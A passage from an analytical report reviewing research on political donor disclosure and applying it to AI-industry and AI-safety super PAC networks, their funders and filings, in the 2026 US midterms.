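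The disclosure thresholds ranged from $1 in seven states to $300 in New Jersey. A cautious supporter in New Jersey could give $200 privately, while one in a $1 state effectively had to choose between being named and giving nothing. In an article for the LSE's blog (2015), La Raja suggested concentrating on big donors and finding ways to inform voters without publishing individuals' private details. Raising a very low threshold would protect the privacy of many small donors, and the public would lose little useful information.

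La Raja's findings and the small effect in the contribution records may both be right. Survey respondents answer a hypothetical question, and many may never have donated. The contribution records cover actual donors, who are presumably less worried about publicity than people who don't donate. Some of those donors may also have been unaware that their details would be public.

### The experiment that never ran

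*Disclosing Disclosure* (Carpenter, Primo and colleagues, 2014) describes a planned experiment that would have tested how donors respond when they know their information will be public. Federal campaigns already tell donors that the law requires campaigns to "collect and report" personal information, but they don't make clear that anyone can look it up online. The researchers asked candidates for Congress to post a clearer notice on their donation pages for two weeks in September 2012. It would have told donors that if they gave $200 or more, their name, address, occupation, employer and donation amount would appear in searchable online databases. The researchers planned to compare the participating campaigns' receipts with those of other campaigns.

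Of the 1,063 candidates contacted, only 78 replied and 21 agreed, which was too few to run the experiment. The 21 had little to lose. Only one was an incumbent, and on average they won 13 percent of the vote.

About a quarter of the campaigns that gave reasons for refusing feared putting donors off, and one candidate compared the request to being asked "to cut my own throat". Others said they were short of staff, could not change their websites or took no contributions. Carpenter and colleagues argue that if disclosure had no drawbacks for candidates, they would have had no reason to refuse.

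The refusals are weak evidence for that conclusion. Fewer than 20 of more than 1,000 campaigns said they feared losing donors, and most of the others never answered. A campaign might also reject any extra text on its donation page a few weeks before an election. Even if enough candidates had agreed, the researchers would not have assigned the notice at random, so the participating campaigns might have differed from the others in ways that affected their fundraising.

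The replies are more useful as evidence about what donors know. One Democratic challenger wrote that most people do not think about their donations being published when they give, and the challenger did not want to remind them. If this is common, past studies may have found small effects partly because donors were unaware of the rules. Disclosure could then deter more people as searchable databases become better known.

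An earlier survey by Carpenter found a similar gap between supporting disclosure in general and accepting it for oneself. Some 82 percent of respondents favored disclosure, but 56 percent opposed publishing their own name, address and occupation, and 71 percent opposed naming their employer.

Complying with disclosure rules is a separate burden on the people running a campaign. In an experiment by the economist Jeffrey Milyo, 255 participants tried to fill in real disclosure forms from California, Colorado or Missouri. They completed 41 percent of the tasks correctly, and nobody got a whole set of forms right. A large company can hire someone to do this work, but a new volunteer group may have to choose between learning the rules and staying out of the campaign.

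### Disclosure and spending by groups

Most of this research is about people who give to candidates. An early draft from 2012, Wood and Spencer's *In the Shadows of Sunlight*, also looked at independent spending, comparing two states that had both lost bans after *Citizens United*. In Michigan, which had strong disclosure rules, independent spending on the governor's race barely changed between 2006 and 2010, from 78 to 79 cents per resident. In Iowa, where the rules were weak, it rose from 5 cents to $1.26. (The draft describes this as an increase of over 250 times, but its own figures give about 25.)

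We would expect this if strong disclosure discouraged groups from spending. But with only one state on each side, any difference between the two governor's races could also explain the result. The comparison is also limited to reported spending. If groups in Michigan had switched to ads they did not have to report, the figures would look the same as if they had not increased their spending.

The draft also tested whether disclosure reduces attack ads. Missouri strengthened its rules between 2004 and 2008, and attack ads fell from 32 to 20 percent of all advertising in its governor's races. In three states that kept weak rules, the average share fell from 10 to 7 percent. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities among ads from the same state, and attack ads fell more steeply in Delaware, which did not strengthen its rules.

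None of these studies tracked where money went when it left a channel after a new disclosure rule took effect. Several recent state laws could make such a study possible, because they require some nonprofits to name donors who could previously stay private. New Mexico expanded its rules in 2019, Arizona in 2022 and Minnesota in 2023. Primo lists these laws in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, a review that criticizes them and describes research on the costs of such laws as "more limited" than research on their benefits.

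Washington State's 2023 law may be the most useful for studying advocacy. It covers grassroots campaigns that urge residents to contact legislators about a bill, which federal lobbying reports leave out. Ads and mailers from these campaigns must list the sponsoring group's top five contributors of more than $1,000.

Researchers could track what the same groups spend on ads, lobbyists and policy reports before and after the law, in Washington and in similar states without such a law. They would need records that do not depend on what groups choose to file, such as the commercial tracking data political scientists already use to count television ads.

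## Studies of whether people use information about funders

Few ordinary donors stop giving when a state publishes their names, but a disclosure rule makes advocates more accountable only if voters or officials use the information. The closest thing to a real-world test of whether they do dates from the 1970s.

### The random audits of Congress

After the 1976 elections, the newly created FEC audited campaign finances in a random 10 percent of House seats. Wood and Grose (2019), in *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, explain that the auditors had come from GAO, where they had audited every Senate campaign. The auditors could not cover all 435 House districts, so they had a computer pick the seats. The audits found violations in 43 percent of cases.

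The FEC randomly chose which members of Congress to audit, so audited and unaudited members should have been alike on average, including in how many had broken the rules. But the FEC exposed violators only among the audited members. *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators' Election Outcomes and Behavior* (Grose and Wood 2021) found that audited members were more likely to retire and had closer races if they ran again. Both effects were stronger for members whose audits had found violations.

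In an earlier account of the work, a 2018 article for the political science site Good Authority, the researchers estimated that violators' vote share was about 5 percentage points lower than that of unaudited members. Audited members also made one more trip home to their districts on average, and violators made three more. *Price hosts professors to discuss campaign transparency* (2017), the student newspaper Daily Trojan's report of a talk, states that audited members were 5 percent more likely to retire or resign if they had no violations, and 10 percent more likely if they did.

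I would not put much weight on the exact figures. Ten percent of the House is about 44 members, so only about 19 would have had violations. An early progress report, Wood and Grose's *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission*, found that audited candidates did better than others, but this result reversed once the researchers had more data. The 5-point estimate also relies on a statistical method that normally assumes a clean audit has no effect of its own, and the extra trips and retirements among members with clean audits suggest that it did.

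Wood and Grose offer a plausible reason. The FEC told reporters that the audits were routine, but it did not publish the list of selected seats at the time of the draw, so voters may have assumed that the agency suspected the audited members of wrongdoing. California's campaign finance regulator avoids this problem by holding its draw in public and posting the results. Congress cut off funding for the federal program, so nobody could repeat the test.

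The audits also took place after Watergate had made voters unusually sensitive to campaign finance violations, and many people are now more willing to tolerate a corrupt politician from their own party. The political scientist Scott Basinger found no link between campaign finance scandals and vote share in the decades since, although Grose and Wood did find one in the 2000s. And the audits exposed lawbreaking, which is much easier to judge than a list of legal donors. The audits are therefore weak evidence that voters care who paid for an ad about AI, though they are good evidence that politicians fear exposure.

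### How a funder's name works as a shortcut

A funder's name can help people guess what a proposal would do without studying it. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested this idea by surveying California voters who faced five competing insurance measures on the 1988 ballot. The measures were complicated, and neither main party clearly supported any of them. Campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from the insurance industry, which routed some of its money through groups that looked like consumer organizations.

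Lupia sorted voters by how much they knew about the measures and whether they knew which ones the industry supported. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. On Proposition 103, which consumer advocates backed, the two groups' support differed by less than 1 percentage point. Support among voters who lacked both kinds of knowledge differed from that of well-informed voters by 49 points.

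A reanalysis of Lupia's data found that the knowledge quiz gave people credit for some answers they left blank, so someone guessing at random would have counted as well informed about half the time. With stricter scoring, the pattern was still present but less clear. The gap on Proposition 103 was about 3 points for voters who knew the industry's position and 36 points for those who did not. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, the voters who knew the industry's position may have differed from the others in other ways that affected their votes.

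Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later built a formal model of when such shortcuts should work, which Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) sets out. A speaker tells a listener that a proposal is better or worse than the alternative. The speaker may be lying, and in the basic version of the model the listener cannot check. Two of the listener's beliefs then matter:

- *c*, the probability that the speaker shares the listener's interests
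- *k*, the probability that the speaker knows something about the proposal that the listener does not

The listener has reason to follow the advice only if *c* is above 0.5 and *k* is above zero. Learning who paid for a message mainly changes *c*. Suppose a driver sees an ad from a group with a consumer-friendly name and puts *c* at 0.7. If the driver then learns that insurers paid for it, *c* might fall to 0.2, and the driver would stop relying on the ad.

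In the model, a speaker can persuade people who believe it shares their interests, but they will choose well only if that belief is correct. Disclosure therefore helps most when a group's name gives a false impression of its backers. It does little when people have already guessed who the backers are or don't recognize the names disclosed. For example, a report that lists an unfamiliar limited liability company as the donor will barely change people's beliefs about whether the group shares their interests.

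### Voters' reactions to hidden donors and broken rules

For *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, Wood (2022) ran two survey experiments on fictional state senate primaries, where voters can't choose by party label because the candidates belong to the same party.

In the 2015 experiment, 504 people read about two candidates, Johnson and Conley. Johnson matched each respondent's ideology, and Conley was usually somewhat more extreme. Half also saw grades from "nonpartisan transparency advocates". Johnson got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported her, while Conley got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required. The grades lowered Johnson's average favorability rating from 55.3 to 45.9 and raised Conley's from 55.3 to 59.9.

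This effect is less striking than it looks. Respondents who saw only the ideology scores rated the two candidates equally, so they evidently didn't care much about the difference in ideology. The grades also helped people judge the information, which a plain list of donors doesn't do.

The more demanding 2019 experiment used a conjoint design, in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately. Wood asked 1,490 people to choose one candidate from each of six pairs. The candidates' profiles included their fundraising totals, professional background, and positions on immigration and sex education.

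| What the profile said | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign missed filing deadlines | Complying with the law | −12 points |
| The campaign left contributions out of its reports | Complying with the law | −12 points |
| The campaign posted a map of its donors by ZIP code | Complying with the law | +2.6 points |
| The candidate discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors | Having such support | +6 points |
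| The candidate raised money for such a group before declaring | Having such support | No significant change |

These effects stayed roughly the same when a candidate disagreed with the respondent on policy, except perhaps in the rare cases where they disagreed completely. They were also fairly similar across parties. Candidates lost 14 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans for breaking disclosure rules, and gained 7 and 5 points for discouraging anonymous money. This similarity is encouraging for anyone who wants a rule that both parties' voters would see as fair.

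However, respondents reacted twice as strongly to a missed deadline as to a candidate's stance on anonymous donors, so much of what Wood measured is a dislike of rule-breaking. Wood also gave the facts to people who had agreed to read them, so the experiment did not measure how many voters would look up a campaign's filings or notice newspaper reports about them.

People may also judge the same funding choice differently depending on who makes it. *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, an experiment on candidates who refuse money from political action committees, found that respondents viewed Black candidates who took that money more favorably than white candidates who did.

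### When party or policy is already known

Wood's results come from primaries because party, when it is available as a cue, tends to matter more than funding. Rhodes and colleagues (2019), whom Wood cites, gave people information about how much a candidate's supporters disclosed. When the candidates were from different parties, party influenced people more than this information did.

Conjoint experiments from 2021 show that the effect of funding can disappear quickly. In these experiments, 390 adults from states that use ballot initiatives chose between fictional candidates for governor. Half saw only financial facts, such as the average donation, the type of the largest donor and whether most of the money came from inside the state. They tended to avoid candidates who relied heavily on one donor, large donations or out-of-state money.

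The other half saw the same financial facts along with each candidate's party, ideology and experience. In this group, almost all the effects of funding were too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage of having a labor union as the largest donor was about a tenth as large as in the first group. Only in-state money still had a clear effect, which was about a third as large.

The participants also voted on four ballot measures after seeing how each side had raised its money. Funding had no clear effect on their votes about marijuana or a carbon tax, and on the minimum wage only in-state money mattered. But on a bond to pay for sewage works, people were more likely to favor the side with more money and smaller average donations. Each measure had only about 750 responses, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, it makes sense that funding matters more when people have no firm opinion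 on the policy.

Primo (2013), in *Information at the Margin*, reached a similar conclusion about ballot measures. In a survey experiment, disclosure added little to what voters could learn from other sources about where interest groups stood. Primo argues that courts should judge disclosure by this added benefit, since no one votes using a disclosure report alone. That seems right, but the benefit depends on how good the other sources are. In the insurance campaign, where industry money flowed through groups that looked pro-consumer, voters could have learned a lot from an accurate list of funders.

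Information about funders is probably more useful to voters on some AI policy questions than on others. A voter who already has a strong view on banning new data centers may not care who funds either side. The same voter may not know whether a technical amendment to a safety bill strengthens or weakens it, and learning that the largest AI companies paid for the campaign in favor would be a useful hint.

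### Funding notices on advertisements

Few people read disclosure reports, so some reformers want to put donors' names on the ads themselves. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people online and showed them a professionally made attack ad against a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. Only the disclaimer at the end varied. Some people saw no disclaimer, and some saw only the sponsor's name, "USA Forward". Others also read that the group did not disclose its donors, or saw the names of four donors who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each.

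The attack ad lowered Erickson's rating by more than 1 point on a 5-point scale in every group, whatever the disclaimer said, and only 16 percent of all participants said they would vote for him. Naming the top donors seemed to weaken the ad a little, but the difference from having no disclaimer was not statistically significant. Erickson got significantly more support from people who saw the donors' names than from people who read that the group kept its donors secret.

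Wood (2021), in *Learning from Campaign Finance Information*, recommends "disclosure disclaimers", which tell viewers that a message has anonymous funders. Montana requires one that reads "this communication is funded by anonymous sources". These notices identify no donors, so they avoid most objections about donor privacy, but they may not influence voters. Dowling and colleagues found that their version did not weaken the ad, and suggest that it was too subtle for the average voter. In the 2021 conjoint experiments, participants were no less likely to choose a candidate whose largest donor was listed as "identity not disclosed".

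Wood's respondents did punish candidates for anonymous support, but they saw that support presented either as a reason for a poor grade or alongside another candidate who had discouraged it. People may need to be told that secrecy was a choice before they hold it against anyone. Dowling and colleagues also note that their ad attacked "special interests", which may have led viewers in every group to think about money in politics.

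Labels identifying who wrote a message have also had little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by an AI model. They told some participants that the author was an AI and others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. Most people believed the labels, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. These labels reveal little about the writer's interests, however, so a label naming a funder could have a different effect.

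### Dismissing an argument because of who paid for it

If disclosure changes how people respond to a message, it may lead them to reject a sound argument. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax, partly because anonymity can keep readers from dismissing a message simply because they dislike its author.

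In a telephone experiment with 1,464 people, Lupia and McCubbins had interviewers say that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. The interviewers then asked whether the spending was a good idea. The host's opinion had more influence on people who thought that he knew about the subject and that he usually agreed with them.

Their model helps separate reasonable distrust from unfair dismissal. A listener who can't check a claim should consider the speaker's interests. Those interests matter much less if the listener can check the claim or the speaker would be penalized for lying. Suppose an AI company's lobbyist tells a legislator that a safety test would cost $5 million per model. The legislator has no easy way to verify this, and the company would benefit from exaggerating. If the lobbyist instead points out that the bill's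 definition of "developer" accidentally covers university students, the legislator can read the definition, so it doesn't matter who paid the lobbyist. Similarly, a legislator has to take a safety group's forecast of a catastrophe partly on trust, and so should consider the group's wealthy donor, but can check the group's reading of a bill against the text.

Real audiences may not weigh information about funders carefully. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people a fictional campaign ad and varied the sponsor, the size of its donors, and whether people learned about the donors from news reports or from the ad. Attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by a candidate, but disclosing a group's donors removed this advantage. With disclosure, groups with small donors did no better than groups with large donors.

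If people were using donors to work out whose interests an ad served, we would expect the effect to depend on what they learned about the donors. Perhaps any information about donors just reminds viewers that somebody paid for the ad. Dowling and colleagues invented the names "Ted Clayton" and "Telanova Technologies", so viewers could not tell from them what the donors wanted, which supports this reading. If it is right, a disclosure rule that covered only one side of a debate would put that side's messages at a disadvantage, regardless of their quality.

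An argument may not get a fair hearing even when its funder is secret. Ridout and colleagues found that an unknown group had an advantage over a candidate making the same attack, so viewers were already reacting to the sponsor. A group can also influence viewers by choosing a pleasant name. I think this is the best answer to the worry that disclosure makes people dismiss arguments because of who funded them. People guess when they don't know who paid, and disclosure at least gives them accurate information to guess from.

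Most of this research is about voters, while much AI advocacy is aimed at legislators and their staff, who have more expertise and can ask questions but also have more to read. Lupia points out that legislatures consider hundreds or thousands of bills, and most members rely on shortcuts for most of them. Staff may therefore find a funder's name more useful than voters do, though experiments on campaign ads can't establish that.

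### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change what the speaker says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who had examined it more closely. The researchers paid the estimators and some advisers for accuracy, but paid other advisers more when the estimator's guess was too high. Some of the advisers with this conflict of interest knew the estimators would learn about it.

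Advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested values about $4 higher, on average, than those whose conflict stayed hidden. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about it, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about giving biased advice once they have warned listeners. Both reasons could apply to a policy expert who lists an AI company's funding on the first page of a report and then feels free to argue the company's case harder.

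The result depends on the setting, though. The advisers could not turn down the conflict of interest and had no professional reputation to protect. Church and Kuang (2009) let listeners pay to punish advisers, and found that disclosure combined with this threat reduced the bias. In policy debates, rival experts and journalists can penalize bias in a similar way by checking a report's claims, provided the report gives its data and methods.

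In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure could improve policy advice even if hardly anyone reads the notices, because some experts would turn down money they didn't want to list. A think tank with several funders can do this fairly easily, but an AI company's own lobbyist or a small safety group that depends on a single donor cannot.

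## The two AI super PAC networks in the 2026 US midterms

In the 2026 midterms, two networks of political committees spent about $64 million on congressional races to influence AI policy. The industry network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation and wants a single federal framework to override state AI laws. The safety network, Public First Action, wants stronger safety rules. Both networks include super PACs, which must name their donors, and a 501(c)(4) group, which generally need not. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC and has a separate 501(c)(4) for issue ads, while Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that funds super PACs. As a result, election filings identify almost everyone who paid for the industry network's election ads, but the donors behind only about 15 percent of the safety network's election money.

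### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC registered in August 2025, funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It runs no election ads of its own. *Leading the Future* (2026), part of a tracker that the AI politics publication Transformer builds from FEC data, puts the super PAC's receipts at $75.54 million by March 31, 2026. Four people gave more than 99 percent of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

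Other sources, including *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), give a total of $125 million. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) reached the same figure in a complaint to the FEC by listing $50 million from the venture capital firm and another $50 million from its founders. However, by the end of March the super PAC had spent $24.39 million and had $51.14 million left, which add up to the lower total. Another $50 million would have left it with about $101 million. The filings probably list the same $50 million under both the firm's name and the founders' names.

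The network itself claims to have raised even more. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The difference could be pledges, money in state committees, or donations to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4). Build American AI doesn't name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference it explains. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the group's launch that Build American AI would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring.

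A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, joined the network late and supports candidates who favor data centers. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists $2.51 million in spending, all of it for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, and no receipts through September 30. The committee started running ads in mid-October. A super PAC that raises money so late may not have to name its donors until after the election. For example, MAGA Inc., a super PAC allied with President Trump, covered October 15 to November 23 in its post-election *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which is dated December 3, a month after the vote.

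### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action funds three super PACs. One of them, Public First, is bipartisan and mostly passes its money on to the other two, which are Jobs and Democracy, for Democratic races, and Defending Our Values, for Republican races.

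The table below combines data from Transformer's *Think Big*, *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* (all 2026). The figures for American Mission come from Koltai and from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, another tracker. Receipts run to September 30 or October 14, except for Leading the Future's, and spending runs to about December 1. Adding up the receipts would double-count transfers within each network.

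| Committee | Received | Main sources | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.5 million (to March) | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | None directly |
| Think Big | $25.0 million | Leading the Future; $500,000 from investor Ron Conway | $18.8 million |
| American Mission | At least $20.3 million | Leading the Future; $250,000 from a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $16.3 million |
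| Building the Future | None reported yet | Not yet public | $2.5 million |
| Public First | $4.9 million | Named individuals; $1.0 million from Public First Action | None directly |
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.7 million | $15.4 million from Public First Action; $4.1 million from Public First | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million from Public First Action; $300,000 from Public First | $7.9 million |

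### Other AI money in the elections

Meta set up its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, lists four, only one of which voters could connect to Meta by its name. American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and META California, with $20 million, were both dormant. Forge the Future worked in Texas state races and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. Together the committees had spent only $1.9 million by June.

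Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4), supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and has the backing of White House adviser David Sacks. It planned to spend $100 million and to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. It describes these donations as an effort to elect candidates who would advance the donors' preferred policies. That description doesn't fit the donations from Anthropic, one of the companies named, because the terms of its gifts bar spending the money on elections.

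### The $24.3 million from unnamed donors

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that the group may spend both gifts only on public education and policy work, not on helping or defeating candidates at any level of government. Public First Action sent its super PACs $1.0 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million, or $24.3 million in total. If it followed Anthropic's terms, it must have raised at least that much from other sources.

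None of the filings name those other donors, so the $24.3 million has no named donors behind it. The super PACs only have to report Public First Action as the contributor, and its only publicly known donor is Anthropic.

The super PACs do name people who gave to them directly. Transformer lists 16 individuals and one organization, which together gave about $4.3 million. The three super PACs received about $28.7 million from outside in total, about 85 percent of it through Public First Action.

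The group's own claims suggest it raised much more from unnamed donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports a total of over $80 million before Anthropic's second gift. Subtracting Anthropic's first $20 million and the $4.3 million in direct gifts, which the total may include, leaves about $56 million.

By April, Public First Action had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million. That month, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies was hiding its own donors. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors as a matter of general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name, defended the arrangement as "pretty standard" and said he had donated to counteract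 the AI industry's political spending.

Cohen is right that the arrangement is common, as Issue One's figures for the main congressional super PACs show. Someone can also consistently think that AI companies should disclose safety risks and that donors may stay private, since an unsafe AI model and an anonymous donation can do very different harms. But neither point helps a voter who wants to know who paid for an ad.

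By the end of September, the amount from unnamed donors had grown from $5.5 million to $24.3 million. Named donors also gave more. Citation Needed's *Public First* dates a $1 million gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to May, and several large gifts from other Anthropic employees to June. Public criticism may have encouraged some people to give openly, but the group didn't change its structure in response.

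These donors could choose more easily than most whether to be named, because they could support the same network through a super PAC that would disclose their names or a 501(c)(4) that would not. Most of the election money went through the 501(c)(4), which is what we would expect if donors were avoiding disclosure. However, some may have given to Public First Action to support its educational work and left it to decide how much to spend on elections. The law also did not change, so we cannot compare donors' behavior before and after a change.

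### How a restricted gift can free other money

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are restricted, meaning that their terms limit what the recipient may spend them on, but they don't limit how the group uses the rest of its budget. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can use that money for its education program and spend the original $30 million on elections. Its election spending would triple, even though none of the company's money went to a super PAC.

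The $20 million gift for education frees up money for Public First Action to spend on elections only if the group would otherwise have paid for the education work itself. If the gift funds additional education work, the group's election budget stays at $10 million. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how the group planned to spend its money before it received the gift, and it has not published that information.

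A restricted gift can also raise the amount that a 501(c)(4) may legally spend on elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that election work can't be such a group's primary activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. A group with $60 million in unrestricted gifts can therefore spend just under $30 million on elections. If it receives another $40 million for education only, its budget rises to $100 million, and it can spend just under $50 million of its unrestricted money on elections.

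Public First Action may not have needed this extra room. It gave its super PACs $24.3 million, a little less than half of the $56 million it apparently raised from unnamed donors. Transformer cautions that the group may have to keep its election spending well below half.

Anthropic's support may also have helped the network's election work because, until April, news organizations widely assumed that the company was paying for the super PACs. Transformer argues that this assumption made the network look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, and may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who supported AI regulation. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction publicly. Anthropic confirmed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions.

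Publishing only a list of Public First Action's donors would have added to this confusion. With "Anthropic, $40 million" at the top, it would have suggested even more strongly that the company was paying for election ads. Readers would also need to know the terms of the gift and who gave the money that did go to elections.

Anthropic said it gave because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. It also said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing stronger regulation, according to WYSU (2026). Paying for public education instead of election ads limits how the money can be used, but only loosely. For example, Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Representative Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad doesn't tell people how to vote, it may not count as political activity under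 tax law.

### Executives who give in a personal capacity

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to the industry's side. He and Anna Brockman say they gave their $25 million in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. The gifts are legally personal, but an executive whose wealth and job depend on an AI company has a strong interest in how the government regulates it, so voters could reasonably want to know about the connection.

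FEC filings reveal some of this because super PACs must ask donors who employs them. Greg Brockman's entry lists OpenAI, but Anna Brockman's has only a note that the committee has requested the information, so a search for gifts from OpenAI employees would miss half of the couple's money.

Anthropic's employees also gave about $3.4 million directly to the Public First super PACs, more than three quarters of all the money from named donors. An account of Anthropic's role that mentioned only the company's restricted gifts would omit these donations.

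An employee's gift does not necessarily reflect the employer's position. Donors to the Public First network include one researcher each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that it groups donors by employer, which helps readers notice patterns, but a total labeled "OpenAI" could combine gifts from the company's president and from a junior employee who supports the other side.

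Companies can also give indirectly. Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate company called Perplex AI. Anthropic had to consider the same legal restriction on government contractors, but it gave in its own name and ruled out election spending.

### Payments through two Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them. In its May complaint, Campaign Legal Center accused Think Big and American Mission of concealing the businesses that produced their ads, polls and mailings. Think Big had reported that 97 percent of its spending went to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had reported that 94 percent went to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

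Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave addresses at mail centers in Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the Leading the Future network. Yet the super PACs reported buying an unusually wide range of services from them, including polling, television advertising, text messages and banking.

A political committee doesn't always have to name its vendors' subcontractors. In a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that listing the main media vendor was enough because the vendor was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

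In a later case, the FEC treated a payment as improperly hidden. The Senate candidate Woody Jenkins had paid for phone calls through his media firm, which had nothing to do with the calls, so that his reports would not name a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Jenkins's campaign settled with the FEC.

The strongest part of the case against Think Big and American Mission is that Lantern and Summit Ridge have no other clients. The evidence that the super PACs control the two companies is circumstantial, since public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. The law is also unsettled. In 2022, three FEC commissioners said that a committee must name the final recipient only when the company in between does nothing but pass the money along. Under that view, the super PACs might not have had to name the final recipients if Lantern and Summit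 Ridge did some real work.

The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they follow campaign finance law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). They kept using the companies. American Mission (2026) listed Summit Ridge as a payee in a June filing, and Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed Lantern for mailings and television ads in August. The two companies had received $38.7 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

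The FEC has not been able to act on the complaint. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and NOTUS reported in May that the commission had been short of that number for more than a year. It was still short in late October.

Vendors' names can matter to the public. A super PAC and a candidate's campaign may break the law if they coordinate through a consultant who works for both, and outsiders can't check for this without knowing who the consultants are. Some vendors might also lose other clients if people knew they worked for the AI industry. But the Delaware companies don't hide Leading the Future's donors, so a new rule that only required groups to identify their donors would not affect this arrangement.

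### Campaign ads that never mention AI

Koltai, writing for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future funded a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also supported both a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, with ads that appealed to opposite views of President Trump. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

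Interest groups commonly run ads on whichever subject will win votes. But the funder's identity is especially useful here, because nothing in the ad suggests a connection to AI. Lupia's insurance study suggests that knowing who funded a message can help voters judge it.

The required disclaimers do not help much with this, because they give committee names, such as "American Mission" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC", that don't mention AI either. A viewer who looks up American Mission will find Leading the Future and can then look up that group's donors, but one who looks up Jobs and Democracy PAC will mostly find Public First Action and can't trace the money any further.

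### What reporters learned from the filings

Journalists and others made good use of the legally required disclosures. On January 30, the day the filings came out, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) identified Leading the Future's largest donors. Transformer's tracker checks for new filings every six hours. Koltai used FEC records to trace ads for opposing parties to a single source of money, and Campaign Legal Center used them to find the payments to the Delaware companies.

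The filings also made it possible to analyze the networks' strategy. In the Intercept investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

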